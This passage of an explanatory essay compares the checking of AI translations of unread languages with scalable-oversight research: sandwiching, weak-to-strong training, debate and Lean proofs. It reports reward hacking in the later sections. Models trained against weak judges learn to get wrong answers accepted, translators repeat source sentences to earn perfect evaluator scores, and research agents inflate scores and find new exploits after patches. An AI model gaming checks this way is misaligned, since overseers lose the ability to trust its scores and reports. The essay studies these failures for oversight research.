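The paper gives an imaginary conversation in which a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive. She replies that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the young whale insists that it was fifty, and she agrees to go in ten more. A translator that always mistakes diving for eating would have the young whale ask for a meal and the mother reply that they ate only ten breaths ago, and the argument would continue as before. Rearranging the turns would make this version just as incoherent as the correct one, so both translations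 would get the same score.

A translator can also score well while getting very little right. Suppose it recognises only greetings and farewells and invents everything else. In a six-turn conversation that starts with a greeting and ends with a farewell, about 97 percent of rearrangements move at least one of them. A judge that noticed this every time, and guessed the rest, would give a score of about 0.98, although the four middle turns were invented. Paradise and colleagues give a similar example, in which every segment starts with a number and the translator gets only the numbers right. They point out that anyone who read the output would notice. A reader would probably notice the invented turns in the greetings example too, because they would be unrelated to one another, but would not catch the translator that confuses diving with eating.

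The second step is also essential because a translator that sees the whole conversation, or remembers earlier turns, can invent a single story and tell it in order. That story would score close to 1 without containing anything the whales said. Recordings could also reveal the order. For example, a whale's calls get fainter as it swims away, so a translator that turned faint calls into goodbyes would score higher. This risk would grow if developers used the score to train translators, a possibility the researchers suggest, because training would reward the use of any clue to the order, even one unrelated to meaning.

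Paradise and colleagues also argue that researchers may not need to play sounds back to animals, at least in the early stages. Playback can do harm; sperm whales have broken off dives after hearing recordings of killer whales. In one calculation, where a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as a playback experiment, a translator learned from recordings alone on a quarter of the budget scores within about 0.05 of one learned through experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. But that scale measures how unlikely a translation seems given the researchers' other observations. When the shuffle test is the only measure, the translator that confuses diving with eating scores as well as the correct one.

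Where the shuffle test is not enough, the researchers suggest adding observations such as the animals' location, feeding patterns and video. These could serve the same purpose as the pictures on the tripod tablet. Developers could freeze the translator, then run it on new recordings and note what the whales did next. If it kept translating a call as "let's eat" and the whales kept diving without feeding, developers would see the mistake.

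## Comparison with laboratory studies of oversight

People translating whale communication cannot ask a whale whether a translation is right. Researchers who study scalable oversight in the laboratory avoid this problem by choosing tasks with known answers, hiding the answers from the supervisors, and counting how often the supervisors are wrong. This gives them error rates, which translation projects can seldom measure. How well those rates apply to translating Yup'ik or Galen depends on how closely the laboratory task resembles the real one.

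### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed the best-known design for such studies in 2021, using health advice as an example. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had learned from a vast amount of medical writing, but by default it imitated a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get that advice out of it. Doctors would grade the result but otherwise stay out of the experiment. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the training should use no data from experts.

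In a sandwiching study, non-experts supervise a model whose ability lies between theirs and that of experts, which gives the method its name. The non-experts are in the position everyone might be in with a system that knows more than any person. The experts check whether the supervision worked.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each.

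| Percentage of correct answers | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The experiment departed from Cotra's design in three ways. Participants could only chat with the model, not train it further. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors never do. The experiment was also small, with results from four people per task and 100 questions per condition after the researchers left out one person from each group who did better alone than the model did.

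Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggested that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. A rough calculation supports this. Someone who knows 43 percent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score:

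0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57

That is what people scored alone. If the same person accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right 57 percent of the time on those questions too, the score becomes:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

This matches the actual result, even on the assumption that no one caught the model in a mistake. For the stories, the same reasoning predicts 72 percent, and participants scored 77. The difference is small for 100 questions, but checking could plausibly explain it, since participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story.

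A person who reads no Greek can't do either of these things with a translation of Galen. They know almost none of the answers, so trusting the model where they are ignorant means trusting it almost everywhere, and they can't look up a quotation in a text they can't read.

### Substitutes for the experts

Sandwiching experiments exclude experts while non-experts work with the model, but need them afterward to evaluate the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses an expert evaluator in its version, in which users with little knowledge of software development direct a model. Ki and colleagues could score English speakers on Spanish translations because many people are qualified to check Spanish, but nobody could score a similar experiment on Linear A, which is undeciphered.

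Delayed evidence can sometimes substitute for experts. The supervisors commit to a translation now, and a later discovery shows whether they were right, as the tripod tablet did for Ventris. But a project can't schedule such a discovery, so a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a Dzongkha translator can't rely on one. A newly discovered text also tests only the words it contains.

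A small expert panel is usually more practical. The team that marked the Galen translations could also have marked the judgements of people who had only the English text and a set of automatic aids. This would have made the Galen study a sandwiching experiment, and its result could have guided the use of those aids on pages that no specialist will read.

The panel may not need anyone who knows the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* derives an unbiased estimate of a system's accuracy from judgements that only rule out an answer. Suppose each damaged word has four possible readings, and a specialist can reliably rule out one of the three wrong ones. If each wrong reading is equally likely to be ruled out, the specialist will exclude a model's wrong reading a third of the time. So if specialists exclude the model's reading in 10 percent of passages,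 its error rate is about 30 percent.

This estimate needs about four times as many passages as one based on full answers to reach the same precision. It would also greatly overstate the model's accuracy if the specialists mostly excluded absurd readings that no model would choose.

### Weak-to-strong training

In sandwiching, people supervise a model. Researchers can run such experiments faster if a small model takes the people's place. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in 2025, sets out the usual procedure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

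1. Train a small, weak model on correct answers.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a strong model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60, and a strong model scores 72 when trained on the weak model's labels and 80 when trained on correct answers, the weak labels recovered 12 of the 20 points between 60 and 80, or 0.6 of the gap. A strong model that only imitated its supervisor would recover 0. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues found that a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the gap when supervised only by a model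 at the level of GPT-2.

In the strongest recent result, reported in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine Claude agents invented and tested training methods for a task in which the model picks the better of two chat responses. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap in five days, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger model with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise.

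Results can also get worse when the new examples differ from those the weak model learned on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image recognition on 19 kinds of corrupted picture, and the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor on 11. A similar change would occur if a translation model learned from labels on royal inscriptions and then worked on merchants' letters.

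A model can be trained without a human supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a logically consistent set of labels in which a model could predict each label from the others, then trained the model on them. One task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. People got 60 percent right, while the model got 80 percent, as high as when it was trained on correct answers.

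Here a model did better than the people who would have supervised it, but the method works only if the model already has the concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem did not involve the sun. Relying on consistency has the same weakness in translation, since a model that always confuses lions with alligators can produce labels that are perfectly consistent with each other.

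Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy. They built harder ones in which:

- Something other than truth stood out, such as a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem.
- Nearly all the training examples were of one kind, as when almost every computer command is harmless.
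- Some questions had no definite answer, so the right response was to be unsure.

No method was reliable on any of these, including training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Combining several predictors helped only partly. An unread language could easily present all three problems. Fluency may stand out more than accuracy, most sentences in a sample may be correct, and the evidence may not settle what some words mean. Christiano wanted a Klingon translator that would report such uncertainty, and these methods can't yet reliably produce one.

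### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate between two models, the method Christiano considered for Klingon. The judge knows less than the debaters, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people judging questions outside their expertise. The questions were about scientific and technological developments such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

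Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. In a comparison group, where a single model argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, too few to show clearly that 57.6 percent is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

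Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance. When panels of identical models discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse was true for panels of different models, which is another reason to avoid judges that resemble one another.

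*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In the study, one model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker one judged it. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

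Their explanation suggests that debate will be hard to use for translation. If a critic claims that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge can work through that case. If a critic claims that *elelisphakos* means sage, a judge with no Greek can look the word up, but no dictionary will settle what *chalkitis* was. Earlier experiments in which debaters could read a text hidden from the judge seem closer to translation, and Carro and colleagues report that debate did well there. But those debaters could quote English stories to English-speaking judges, and quotations don't help a judge who can't read the language.

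Both debaters may also be wrong. All three models in the Galen study failed on the same passages, so if two of them had debated, each might have argued for a different wrong mineral.

A weak supervisor may be more useful if it doesn't have to give a verdict. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answer, and the strong model revises it. The method is meant for tasks too hard for the critic to solve or judge, and it improved results on reasoning tests. Bible consultants do something similar when they ask a translation team who "us" includes. The question can help the team find its own mistake even if the consultant doesn't know the word.

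### Honest error and gaming

The translation cases differ from the future that many oversight researchers worry about because a translator that makes a mistake is usually not trying to pass the check. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini were not rewarded for good marks from the classicists. A model trained against a check can learn to satisfy it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without any intent, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, and deceiving the checker may be easier than doing the work.

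A clean result from a judge is weaker evidence of quality when the translator was trained against that judge. Suppose a translator makes errors in 100 of 1,000 sentences and the judge catches 80 of them. If the developer corrects those, 20 errors remain. If the developer instead trains the translator until the judge finds no errors, the translator may have improved, leaving only the 20 errors that the judge misses. It may also have learned to make more errors of that kind, in which case 100 or more could remain with the same perfect score. An expert who read 100 random sentences would expect to find about two errors if 20 remained, and at least ten if 100 or more did.

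In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking on competition-style mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. A Gemini model wrote solutions, and a weaker Gemini model determined the reward by judging whether they were right. The researchers had the true answers but used them only for measurement.

Accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write in ways that made the judge accept wrong answers, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Someone who saw only the reward would have thought training was going well. A developer who had the true answers could have stopped training at the peak, but if the output were in a language nobody at the company reads, the developer would have no way to tell when accuracy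 had peaked.

Adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution largely prevented the decline. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the true answers determined the reward. By the measure used in weak-to-strong studies, debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the latter two. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two-point gain.

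Without a word limit, the critic also learned to game the judge by writing at length, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce this behavior by default unless developers restrict the debaters. They think the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

Translation is one of those tasks, and gaming has already occurred there. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate using scores from reference-free evaluators, including MetricX, which had the best average in the test by Ibrahim and colleagues. These evaluators miss some errors. For example, a Korean translation scored well when it should have been in Chinese. In some languages, training led the model to repeat the source sentence, because the evaluator gave an exact copy a perfect score.

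To fix this, Liu and colleagues added a check of the language, similar to the one in Google's round-trip score, and another that matches words in the translation with words in the source. Their best model clearly outperformed the model it started from on 1,414 translation directions when they compared its output with human references. But each new check covers a fault that somebody noticed. Matching words by similarity of meaning may not distinguish "lion" from "alligator", and training a model on its own round trips pushes it to exploit that kind of gap.

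The same pressure affects AI agents that do oversight research. The Claude agents in the weak-to-strong project repeatedly raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. When the researchers patched the test environment, the agents found other ways. The researchers concluded that the agents' ideas need to be tested on entirely separate data. The new scan of the Herculaneum scroll was convincing for a similar reason, since nobody could have trained the 2023 ink detectors to fit it.

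### The case that honest error is harder

One could object that this focus on gaming gets the priorities wrong. In many fields, people can't yet catch mistakes that a model isn't trying to hide.

The studies by Recchia and colleagues are the best evidence for this view. They used GPT-4 and told participants that it was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people discussed questions with the model, which answered 75 percent of them correctly. Half the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In the other study, people read the model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, after doing research online. Giving them the model's advice on how to check its claims didn't help.

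Nobody had trained the model to persuade these people. They already believed it was usually right and found reasons to agree with it. An English speaker comparing a round-trip translation with the original could make the same mistake, as could a Bible consultant who has come to trust a drafting tool.

Methods designed to stop models from gaming oversight don't necessarily help here. Debate rewards a model for exposing its opponent's errors, which helps only if the model knows enough to recognize them. No reward will bring out the meaning of a plaster ingredient's name if that name hardly appears in the training data. Bodkin and colleagues also say they know of no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, a problem that a translation agency with one Yup'ik reader and 10,000 pages already has.

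For translation, this view is mostly right at present. A model with nothing to gain could have made every critical error in the Galen study. But the view applies to a finished model whose work somebody inspects. During training, developers who lack human translations have a strong reason to use whatever automatic score they have, and the more they train on it, the less they can infer from it.

### Proofs that a machine can check

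Mathematics has a check on AI output that is much harder to game. In 2026 AI systems proved famous open problems with arguments that few people can follow. Some of these results also have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Confident writing does not affect the check, which works even if nobody understands the proof.

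Checking in Lean is stricter than the answer key that Kenton and colleagues used. A model can match an answer key through faulty reasoning, but Lean would reject the faulty step.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean will accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) equals 0 for every natural number *n*, although the answer in ordinary arithmetic is −1. The proof is valid because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is also easy to prove, but no case can satisfy those assumptions. Lean can't detect either problem because it has no access to the mathematician's intent. Someone who knows the field has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

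That still saves experts a great deal of time, because the statement and its definitions may fill only a few pages, while the proof runs to many thousands of lines that nobody needs to read.

A translation has no equivalent of those thousands of lines. To verify one in the same way, somebody who can read the Greek would have to write down formally what it means. Software can check parts of the job, such as whether a verse is missing or whether 30 hours has become 300. But even with Lean, people have to judge whether a sentence says what its author meant, and in a translation they have to do this for every sentence.
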